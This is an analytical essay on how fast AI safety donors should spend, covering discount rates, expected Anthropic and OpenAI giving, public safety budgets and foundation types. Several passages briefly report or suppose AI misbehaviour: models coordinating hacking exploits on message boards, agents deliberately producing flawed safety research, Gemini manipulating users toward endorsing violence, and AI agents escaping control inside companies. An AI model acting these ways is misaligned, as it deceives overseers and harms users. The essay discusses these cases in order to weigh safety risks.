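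This is close to MacAskill's own worry about real-world experience, which he thinks might undermine the whole argument. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson says that AI could keep making itself smarter even if it performed well in the lab but badly in the real world. If both are right, a funder who waits would do badly, because AI would advance quickly while the funder still learned at the usual speed.

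Some projects are slow for physical reasons. Denkenberger, a commenter on Manifund's post, gives the examples of growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. AI could design better experiments, but the plants would still need time to grow. Denkenberger wants this work finished well before AGI, because the risk of nuclear war and pandemics may rise as AGI gets close.

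### Opportunities that close before the explosion

MacAskill himself argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written with Fin Moorhouse, that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems, because some challenges arise early and some opportunities close early. The challenges include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. A group could use AI to seize power before a saver had spent anything.

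Manifund's main example is elections. It expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American election and probably a lot more in 2028, and it thinks having wise leaders in charge during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. The winner of the 2028 presidential election will take office in January 2029, so a donor who waits until then cannot influence who wins. But $500 million would be only 2.5% of the 2026 total, and donors may disagree about which leaders are wise. Money already in an American charitable foundation cannot go to candidates.

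Technology for verifying agreements on AI may be a better example for charities. In August, Mowshowitz reviewed a policy proposal for philanthropists to fund prize competitions in this area. Countries could use the technology to check whether others were keeping to limits on AI development, but only if it was ready before they needed it.

Mowshowitz, who now helps to distribute large sums, goes further than Manifund. He argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. If things go badly, people will be dead or will already have lost by the time the saver spends. If things go well, funding will be abundant and the moments when money mattered most will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI may bring the danger sooner, but he accepts hedging across different futures and saving for personal use.

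His argument is convincing if the outcome becomes clear quickly, but it leaves out the case that MacAskill and Davidson care about most, in which AI is already doing valuable research and the outcome is still open. A large reserve could do a great deal if that period lasts several years, but a saver would hardly have time to spend it if the period lasts a few weeks.

### What divides the two sides

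Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, attributes the dispute to different views on how much possible futures vary in value. MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, most futures will be far worse than the best one. Someone with this view has less reason to concentrate on survival, and may find it easier to see how to improve the future once the explosion has begun. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill similarly said that most of the benefit of shaping AI models' character comes in worlds where the AI is aligned.

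The view is easy to express in numbers. Give the best possible future a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0. If P is the chance of catastrophe and V is the average value of the futures in which people survive, then

expected value = (1 − P) × V

Lowering P by one percentage point adds V/100 to the expected value, while raising V by one adds 1 − P.

| Chance of catastrophe (P) | Average value if people survive (V) | Gain from lowering P by one point | Gain from raising V by one |
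|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 80 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If V is 10, improving the surviving futures matters more than making survival likelier, even if the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If V is 80, the two goals matter about equally, and survival comes first if the danger is high. So the disagreement about V affects priorities more than the disagreement about P does. This helps explain Denkenberger's complaint that MacAskill hardly discusses risk in the podcast, since someone who puts V very low can take the risk seriously and still focus on other things.

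But a low V is not enough to justify saving. Gaining a point could cost much more for one goal than for the other, and the choices that determine how good the future is may happen early. If AI companies settle their models' values before 2029, a donor who wants better futures should spend before then.

The two sides also disagree about whether to trust AI labour before alignment is solved. Manifund thinks that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over. Timing is a problem for donors who save for alignment research, because they need the work done before alignment is solved, when the AIs they pay to do it may be untrustworthy.

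Recent events give some support to this concern. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI spent months training models that were using message boards to coordinate hacking exploits. He would have been reluctant to use Astra even to defend computer systems until OpenAI explained what had happened. A large grant for AI labour would probably pay for many agents working together, and if they had their own aims, they could produce deliberately flawed safety research.

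Donors can reduce the danger by buying work that people or simpler programs can check. For example, an untrusted AI can search for security holes because an engineer can confirm that each one is real. The danger is greater with research strategy or moral philosophy, where a subtle error could go unnoticed for years. Manifund also wants to use more AI for good, but it wants to start now, while people still have some control.

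### Handing over the giving

MacAskill returned to the subject with Mia Taylor in October 2026, in the Forethought podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*. They discussed why buying AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable, and suggested that wealthy donors consider handing off much of their giving to other people.

That could help the founder of an AI company, who would probably be busier during an intelligence explosion than at any other time in their working life, just when the plan calls for spending most of the fund. MacAskill, quoted by Manifund, has also raised the possibility of having an aligned AI run a foundation, but a donor could not safely do that until such an AI existed. People could take over much sooner, and making substantial grants before the explosion would give them practice.

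## How expected new donors change the right pace

Manifund's main reason for granting sooner is that other donors will soon have far more money to give. Donors who share a goal should set this year's grants as if all their money were in one fund, including money that some of them cannot spend yet. A donor who has cash now and expects others to start giving later should therefore spend faster than it would if it were the only donor.

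Suppose a funder has $10 billion in cash and uses the 7.4% discount rate for a ten-year median timeline. If η is 1, it should grant $740 million this year. Now suppose other donors own $30 billion in shares, will soon be able to sell them, and want to give all the proceeds to AI safety. The best total to grant this year from the combined $40 billion is $2.96 billion. Only the first funder can pay yet, so it should grant almost 30% of its own money this year and leave more of the later grants to the others. If the others could not sell for five years, that pace would use up the funder's cash too early, so it should start at about $2.4 billion instead.

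In Trammell's example, the small patient fund saved because the large impatient fund was going to shrink. With new donors expected, the large sums come later and the early years are short of money, so the same reasoning favours early grants.

Coefficient Giving's faster spending on AI safety fits this principle. In July 2026 it also raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work in the future, according to KQED.

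### Money pledged, saleable and granted

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money that depend on those shares.

Anthropic's co-founders have made the largest pledge, 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Less than a month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had valued it at about $79 billion using the last private share price. In its listing documents Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

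The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. The fund has no timetable for giving the money away. The third pool comes from employees. About half of them pledge shares, and Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. Canelakes cites estimates for this pool that come to about $66 billion at the listing price, most of it from the company's match.

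Together the three pools are worth about $248 billion, or a sixth of Anthropic's valuation. That is a little below the 20% of shares that the company says it will dedicate to the public good, as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

Little of the new donors' money can become grants before spring 2027. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and four releases between 15 December and 2 February free another 1.3 billion. But lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares in all. Many employees have to keep most of their shares until spring, and the restrictions end by mid-May for most holders. The founders may have to keep some of theirs until November 2027. Employees can then put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum yearly payout,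 so the money they donate may not reach a charity for years.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a stake of similar size. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that the stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) gives $130 billion, probably from an older valuation. The foundation has committed $25 billion but has set no deadline for spending it.

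The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, but that year is a poor guide to its pace because it began the year with only $14 million and OpenAI didn't complete the restructuring that created the foundation's stake until October. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, says that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. At that rate of approval, it would need almost 17 years to commit the whole $25 billion.

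| Source | Pledged or held | When it can be spent | Granted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | No total announced |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | None announced |
| Anthropic's employees, with match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | No total announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion, of which $25 billion committed | No end date | $41 million in 2025, $1 billion approved in 2026 |

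Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research will stay inside the company. It suggests that the fund might support traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and could address problems such as AI's effects on workers. Only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes, AI resilience, deals with the risks of AI. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits, which it lists in *Supporting Communities* (2026). Anthropic's employees can choose their own causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for their money. The $40 billion a year that Stan reports is a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, for all of American philanthropy, so it is a poor guide to how much AI safety will receive.

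### Whether new money makes old money worth less

Manifund gives the example of a donor who can grant $1 billion this year, which would be half of all funding, or wait until the money, held in AI shares, has grown to $10 billion. It supposes that new donors are waiting to give $100 billion a year, and that their wealth is also in AI shares, so their giving grows tenfold to $1 trillion a year. The first donor's $10 billion is then 1% of funding instead of 50%. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding, giving now is 50 times as good.

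Taken literally, this assumption means that donors as a group achieve the same total however much they give. That might be roughly true of an election, where what matters is each side's relative spending. It is a strange assumption for research, where more money usually buys more results. For a small gift, though, it is equivalent to an η of 1, because in both cases the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to total spending.

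The table repeats the comparison for several values of η. A score of 1 means the good $1 billion would do if every dollar did as much good as the first dollar the donor adds this year.

| η | $1 billion now | $10 billion later | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | Wait, 10 times as good |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 1.26 | Wait, 1.4 times as good |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | Give now, 2.6 times as good |
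| 1 | 0.69 | 0.01 | Give now, 70 times as good |

Waiting is better only if η is below about 0.35. MacAskill and Davidson could accept a value that low, because they expect that funders could spend very large sums on AI labour without it becoming much less useful.

The example also seems to mix AI safety funding with giving to all causes. A gift of $1 billion is roughly half of this year's AI safety funding, but $100 billion a year is more than twice what Berger expects AI wealth to add to American giving for every cause. If a tenth of Berger's $40 billion goes to AI safety and then grows tenfold, the saver's $10 billion is added to $40 billion a year instead of $1 trillion. Giving now is then about three times as good as waiting if η is 1, but waiting is 1.8 times as good as giving now if η is 0.5. The break-even η rises to about 0.67, so Manifund's conclusion is still plausible, but the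 case for it is no longer overwhelming.

Manifund's point about who owns AI shares still holds after this correction. If η is 1, a rise in share prices that multiplies everyone's money equally gives the saver no advantage, because each dollar loses value as fast as the number of dollars grows. The saver gains only by earning a higher return than other donors.

### What the estimates imply for the next grant

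Stein-Perlman's estimate of almost $100 billion is for AI safety alone. He made it before Anthropic's listing and expected most of the money to come from Anthropic. He also mentioned that another reasonable person thought the total was about $40 billion. At the listing price, those sums are 40% and 16% of Anthropic's three pools. Even the lower total would therefore require many of the new donors to care about AI safety, unless a lot of money comes from elsewhere.

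Suppose donors grant a tenth of the available money each year, compared with about $1 billion in total now, and the usefulness of a given level of spending does not change. A dollar that someone saves until then has to grow by the following amounts to do as much good as a dollar granted today:

| Available for AI safety | Yearly grants | Growth needed if η = 0.5 | Growth needed if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
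| $10 billion | $1 billion | None | None |
| $40 billion | $4 billion | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

Expected new donors can change the right pace even if yearly grants stay below $10 billion. Stein-Perlman expects yearly grants to double to about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shareholders can sell. If η is 1, as he guesses, a donor who holds money from December 2026 until May 2027 would need a return of about 100% to break even. He recommends spending more now, even though he thinks very high investment returns are possible.

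But he says the good opportunities that remain are several times worse than the average grant, because funders have already paid for the best work. Someone who uses the field's past successes to predict what another $1 billion would achieve will expect too much.

### Small donors who can move first

The two sides of the 2026 dispute come closest to agreeing about small donors, who may be able to start projects before the large funders arrive. New funders will at first choose mostly among existing organisations, so a donor who pays to start one in 2026 can influence where much larger sums go in 2028.

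Suppose a donor spends $1 million to start five groups, and one of them becomes good enough to use $20 million a year from large funders. The donor can't take credit for the full $20 million, because the funders would otherwise have spent it on something else. If the group does 25% more good per dollar than that alternative, the gain is equivalent to giving the large funders another $5 million a year. With $40 billion available and an η of 1, each of those later dollars does a quarter as much good as a dollar today. The gain is therefore worth $1.25 million a year in today's terms, which exceeds the original $1 million within a year. If the group is no better than the alternative, the donor's only gain is the work the group did before the large funders arrived.

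Small donors can also decide faster. Good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, and perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. A donor who knows a researcher personally and can judge the work adds to that capacity. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar of Good Ventures' money it grants to AI safety, because they are often projects it cannot easily fund itself.

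Some recipients need money from particular kinds of donor. METR evaluates OpenAI's models, so it cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation without damaging its independence. American law also limits what one person can give directly to a candidate's campaign to about $7,000, so a billionaire can give no more than that, while a thousand small donors can together give up to about $7 million.

Donors whose wealth is in locked shares may be able to give earlier by borrowing against their future giving or by arranging a swap with someone who has cash. For example, an Anthropic employee might promise $1 million to global health in 2028 if a global health donor gives $1 million to AI safety now. The global health donor takes the risk that the employee's shares fall or the employee changes their mind, so might reasonably ask for more than $1 million in return.

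### If the money comes late, goes elsewhere or shrinks

Existing donors could spend too much if they treat pledges as money already donated. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KQED, expects AI donors to act with unusual urgency, but says few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortune.

The chance that new money will not appear should reduce early spending by more than a simple average suggests. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the other $30 billion exists, and the funder with $10 billion will soon find out whether it does. The best budget is then about $1.18 billion a year, less than the $1.85 billion that the average of the two possible totals, $25 billion, would justify. If η is 1, spending too much when no new money is coming does more harm than spending too little when it is.

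Funders will find the total hard to plan around because it depends on Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 four days later, according to Canelakes. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of the three pools by about $3 billion, three times what safety nonprofits spend in a year. MarketWatch warns that the lock-up releases could push the price down as more shares come up for sale, and a wider crash in AI shares would lower it much further.

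Expected money for AI safety has disappeared before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, seemed to have greatly increased the money available, and people left their jobs to start new organisations. The fund collapsed within months. More people were then competing for about as much money as before, so funders turned down projects they might earlier have supported. FTX is a poor comparison for Anthropic's shares in that the shares are a real asset, but recipients could still be left unable to pay salaries if the expected donations didn't arrive.

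A funder should save more if it thinks the pledges will go to other causes or lose their value, but not simply because they will take a long time to pay out. Money that arrives late still leaves the early years short of funding, which is a reason for existing donors to give sooner. If it arrives after the decisive choices are over, it won't help AI safety, but existing donors still have no reason to hold their own cash until then.

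Faster spending could also attract poor projects. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific work, told the Associated Press that giving money away is hard. When money is easy to get, people with weak ideas apply more often and grantmakers have less time to check each application. A few embarrassing failures could make new donors distrust the whole field.

But waiting for the new donors might make this problem worse. If grants have to rise from $1 billion to $4 billion a year within three years, they can grow steadily by 59% a year. If they stay flat in the first year, they have to double in each of the next two. Existing donors can reduce the problem by starting many projects with small grants and renewing the ones that do good work, which would also give the new donors a record to judge those projects by.

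## How government and company spending on safety changes philanthropy's role

Governments and AI companies also pay for AI safety work, and they can raise their budgets much further than most donors can. If they take over work that charities now fund, a donated dollar will add less in a few years than it does today, which is a reason to give sooner. This reasoning holds only if all the money buys the same things, but some of what donors fund becomes more useful when governments and companies spend more.

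### How fast a dollar loses value

Suppose donors spend $1 billion a year on AI safety, both now and in five years, while governments and companies increase their annual spending from $1 billion to $5 billion. The total triples from $2 billion to $6 billion, so if η is 1, a dollar granted in five years does a third as much good as one granted today.

That is the worst case for waiting, because it assumes that every government or company dollar replaces a charitable one. The table counts only the share of this spending that replaces charity.

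| Share that replaces charity | Relevant total now | Relevant total in five years | Value of a later dollar | Growth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $6 billion | 0.33 | 3-fold |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 0.43 | 2.3-fold |
| 10% | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.73 | 1.4-fold |
| 0% | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 | None |

At a 5% return, a dollar grows to only $1.28 in five years, so granting now is better if more than about 7% of government and company safety spending replaces charity. At a 20% return, the threshold is about 59%.

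### What governments spend

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, had a budget of £66 million for the year to March 2026. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), then planned to spend £60 million a year until 2030 to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that covers the three years from April 2027, the budget will rise to £100 million a year. These figures leave out much of the institute's computing, because it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing resources.

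The institute also runs grant programmes. The UK government opened its £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025. Its larger Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend, had over £27 million by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* shows that £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller philanthropic funds, so counting the whole sum as public spending would count some charitable money twice.

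The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, NIST, as members of Congress note in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). For 2027, the White House has asked for an increase from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The increase's stated purposes include speeding up the worldwide adoption of American AI, so only part of it is safety spending.

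The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it enforces the EU's AI law as well as studying safety, and it hires outside groups for some of the technical work. Research councils are even harder to compare: UKRI, which funds most British public research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, but that covers AI of every kind.

The British and American institutes together have roughly $90 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If their budgets grow fivefold in five years while donors keep spending $1 billion a year, a dollar donated at the end of that period would do only a quarter less good than one donated now, even if every public dollar replaces a charitable one. Investing the money at a 5% annual return would make up most of that loss. The case for spending quickly therefore depends mainly on how much companies spend.

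### What companies spend

Companies probably spend far more on safety than the public institutes do, but outsiders can only guess how much. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta do not seem to publish yearly totals for their safety research. A company that employed 200 safety researchers at a yearly cost of $1 million each would spend $200 million a year before paying for computing. A published total would be hard to interpret, because filters that block dangerous requests, for example, count as safety spending under some definitions and as an ordinary product cost under others.

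Companies also give to outside researchers, though often in credits for their own products. Amazon's cloud business gave the Alignment Project £5 million in credits at its launch in July 2025, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for research on models with public weights, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists access to OpenAI products worth about $120,000. The largest of these gifts is up to £200 million in model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to a new British biosecurity laboratory, twice the laboratory's £100 million in public funding.

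Safety groups cannot pay salaries with computing credits from an AI company, and the credits probably cost the company less than their stated value. A donor who treats them as cash will overestimate how much company money is available to the field. Credits are most useful to groups that already have staff and need computing, and more of the field may be in that position as AI does more of the research.

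### Work that others take over

Donors can add the least to routine testing for well-known dangers. The AI Security Institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026). Companies have a similar advantage in alignment research on the largest models because they own the models and the chips. A charity could spend $100 million on such research and still have to work with weaker systems.

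Academic alignment research is another area where other funders may act before a patient donor does. The AI Security Institute offers researchers up to £1 million each through the Alignment Project, along with advice from its own scientists. A foundation that waited until 2028 to support the same researchers might find that they already had enough money.

Company spending can also make charitable work more expensive without replacing it. METR has to compete on pay with leading AI companies for people who might otherwise work there, according to its head (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). If salaries double, a grant to an independent evaluator buys half as many years of work. A donor who expects pay to rise has a reason to fund such groups early, even if no one else will ever fund their work.

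### Work that becomes more useful

A finding about a dangerous model matters more when a government can act on it. Suppose a nonprofit's test has a 5% chance of changing a company's behaviour if the company can ignore the result, and a 30% chance if a regulator can demand changes. The same test is then six times as valuable once the regulator exists.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants based on this idea, totaling nearly $1.2 million. The largest gave $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the EU AI Office needed before it was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for similar work. A third grant, of $63,000, supports a group whose common format for test results CAISI has adopted. Founders Pledge raises money for such projects, so it has an interest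 in presenting them as essential, but small agencies with new duties plausibly do need outside help. The House bill on CAISI would cap the number of technical experts the agency can hire.

Donors can also pay for work that governments and companies would rather avoid. A company is unlikely to fund a campaign for stricter regulation of its own models, and public institutes' priorities change with their governments. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the minister told Parliament that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, and that bias and freedom of speech were not central to its work. As companies and agencies grow, there is also more work for watchdogs that check whether companies keep their safety promises and whether agencies use their powers.

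### Why the source of an evaluator's money matters

An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to keep that company happy. METR therefore takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It relies mostly on donations from foundations and individuals, with some support from the AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU AI Office.

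Under this rule, METR can't accept much of the new money from AI shares. Donors with no ties to an AI company can still give to METR, so their donations may remain valuable there even if other parts of the field have more money than they can use. The rule is harder to apply to pooled funds, because their contributors may include people who work at AI companies. METR accepts money from one such fund, run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

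An evaluator with independent funding is still not fully independent, because it needs access from the companies it evaluates. According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced plans to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. The companies can black out some confidential material before publication and could end the access.

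A company that paid assessors' salaries could threaten their jobs as well as their access. Donors can remove that pressure fairly cheaply by paying the salaries themselves. Twenty assessors at $500,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety grants for 2026. Assessors are in demand now because companies have started to let them in, and donations may achieve less once companies have settled on other arrangements.

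### What American charities may spend on politics

American tax law allows ordinary charities to lobby on legislation, within limits, but bars them from supporting or opposing candidates. A charity that chooses the law's numerical test may spend up to a fifth of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, with a cap of $1 million a year.

| Charity's yearly spending | Most it may spend on lobbying | Share |
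|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 6% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

A donor who makes a $17 million charity six times larger therefore buys no extra lobbying. Private foundations face stricter rules and owe a penalty tax if they pay for lobbying directly, although they can give general support to charities that lobby. Charities and foundations can both pay for research and nonpartisan analysis that lawmakers may use.

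Social welfare organisations, called 501(c)(4)s after a section of the US tax code, can lobby without limit. They can also take part in elections if that is not their main activity. But donors cannot deduct gifts to them. If a deduction would save a donor 35 cents on the dollar, giving $1 to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor as much as giving $1.54 to a charity. Many donors prefer the deduction, and others avoid politics because it could damage their reputation.

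Political work on AI safety can stay short of money while research has plenty, even if charitable wealth grows a lot. Donors who hold shares personally should decide how much to keep for politics before they move the rest into a charitable fund, because they cannot withdraw money once it is in the fund.

### Drawing in public money

Charitable spending can cause some of the growth in safety spending by governments and companies. For example, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though the model refused to endorse it when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A fairly small nonprofit project seems to have led a much richer company to take on the work.

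Influencing public budgets could be worth more. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, which would add $480 million over the six years. He withdrew the amendment in June 2026 because nobody yet knew the right amount. If $5 million of advocacy raised the chance of the larger budget by two percentage points, it would bring in $9.6 million on average, or $1.92 for each dollar spent. If a dollar at CAISI does half as much good as a charitable dollar, the advocacy roughly breaks even. Congress also often provides less than a bill authorises.

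There is little evidence on how much such advocacy achieves. ARI, an American advocacy group, welcomed a funding bill that raised NIST's budget and gave $30 million to a shared computing resource for researchers, but its campaign may not have caused the increases. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money brings in £2 of private research spending on average. That estimate covers research in general, and it measures how much private money public spending attracts, not how much public money a charitable gift would attract.

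Government matching could make later gifts worth more than the values in the first table. If half of outside spending replaces charity, a dollar given in five years is worth 0.43 times as much as a dollar given now. A one-for-one government match would double that to 0.86, and the donor would then need a return of about 3% a year to break even by waiting. But the donor would need a good reason to expect a match that depends on the gift, since a government that already wants to fund the work may spend the money anyway.

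### Keeping a reserve for budget cuts

Public budgets can also shrink. In January 2026, Congress mostly rejected large cuts that the White House had proposed for American science agencies that year, but the White House then asked for similar or deeper cuts in 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The new request would cut NIST's budget by 28%, excluding projects chosen by individual members of Congress, although CAISI's share would grow. In July, the senior White House science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Congress has still not settled the budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27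 Appropriations Bills*.

British funding has been just as hard to predict. In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge feared that the government might dismantle the AI Security Institute, and gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend it. A few months later, the government promised the institute an extra £120 million. The campaign may have helped, or the institute may have been in less danger than it seemed. A donor who had saved money to keep the institute's work going would not have needed to spend it.

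Public cuts would not make a reserve for the whole field much more valuable. If the British and American institutes closed and donors still spent $1 billion a year, total spending would fall by about 8%, and an extra dollar would become only 9% more valuable. Donors also could not fully replace the institutes, because they could hire the former staff but could not give them the government's access to secret intelligence or a regulator's legal powers.

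A reserve makes more sense for particular nonprofits that depend on public contracts. Suppose a nonprofit gets half its income from a government and has a 20% chance of losing that income next year. If the value of a dollar to the nonprofit is inversely proportional to its income, a dollar held for a year at a 5% return is worth 1.26 times as much on average as one granted now. This holds only until the lost income has been replaced, so the funder needs to keep back no more than the income at risk, and it has to be able to pay before the nonprofit's staff leave.

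## Perpetual, patient and spend-down foundations

A funder who keeps money for later also has to choose what kind of institution will hold it. That choice affects how much the institution must legally spend each year and who will control the money when it is needed.

A perpetual foundation spends about as much as its investments earn, so its capital lasts indefinitely. A patient fund spends much less than it earns, so its capital grows. A spend-down foundation gives away everything by a set date. Suppose each starts with $10 billion and earns 5% a year after inflation. The perpetual foundation can pay out $500 million a year forever. The patient fund, if it pays out 0.5% a year, has about $24 billion after 20 years. The spend-down foundation, if it closes after 20 years, can pay out about $800 million a year until then.

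### What the law requires

American law sets a general minimum payout only for private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets for each year, and has until the end of the following year to do so. Grants and reasonable running costs both count toward the minimum. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, rising to 100% if it still does not make up the shortfall.

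Public charities, which include most universities and hospitals, have no such minimum. Donor-advised funds have none either, and a private foundation can meet its 5% by moving money into one, where it may sit for years. Operating foundations run their own programmes instead of mainly making grants. They must spend 85% of their income on those programmes, or about 4.25% of their investment assets if that is less.

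Some legal systems also limit how long a charity may save its income. In England and Wales, a charitable trust generally cannot accumulate income for more than 21 years. The limit covers dividends and interest but not rises in share prices, so a patient fund can still grow, though more slowly. In the mid-twentieth century, Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, set up trusts meant to accumulate income for 500 to 1,000 years. Pennsylvania's courts found this unreasonable and ordered the trustees to pay out the income every year.

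The 5% minimum is close to the best rate for some AI safety funders and far too low for others. With a 5% return and the other assumptions used earlier, it is the best rate for a median timeline of about 15 years. If η is 1, paying out 5% is as bad for a funder with a 24-year median as losing 8% of its money on the first day. The equivalent loss is 7% for a ten-year median and 42% for a four-year median. A board that expects AI within a few years should therefore not treat the legal minimum as a normal budget.

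### Four funds

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia as loan funds. The cities were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest for another hundred years, when it would be worth about £4 million, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990 Boston's fund had nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's had just over $2 million.

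Both cities started with the same sum and the same instructions, so much of the gap between them probably comes from how they managed the money. The instructions also went out of date as apprenticeships declined. Fewer borrowers qualified, and Boston's managers put most of its fund into other investments. But both funds lasted two centuries without either city simply taking the money, and Boston's first payout helped found a technical college that still exists.

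The Patient Philanthropy Fund started much later, with $1 million in 2021. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists its investments at $3.25 million, initially in a global share index. The fund can wait decades or even centuries for an exceptional opportunity. Until then, it makes one small grant a year to keep its managers in practice. In 2025 it gave METR $5,393, about 0.17% of the fund.

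The fund is supposed to become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. When the fund launched, Founders Pledge added that the ten-year rule would apply only if the fund had at least $10 million by then. To reach $10 million by late 2031, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from investment returns and new gifts combined. Founders Pledge pays the running costs for now. If the fund paid them, even $50,000 a year would use up 1.5% of its money.

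Five years is too short to show whether the fund will keep to its aims. Its managers, who include Trammell and Vivalt, also face a difficult decision soon about whether to spend the money. They call the fund an emergency fund for humanity, and if transformative AI is only a few years away, the emergency may already have started. The tiny grants so far give little evidence of how the managers would recognise the right moment to spend.

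The board of Atlantic Philanthropies, by contrast, decided in 2002 to spend all its money within the lifetime of its founder, Chuck Feeney. Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, had founded it in 1982 and given it almost everything he owned. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. It missed the large rise in share prices after 2016, but Feeney lived to see it close, so later trustees never had a chance to change its aims. The 14 years between the decision and the last grant are a warning to AI safety funders that spending down can be slow.

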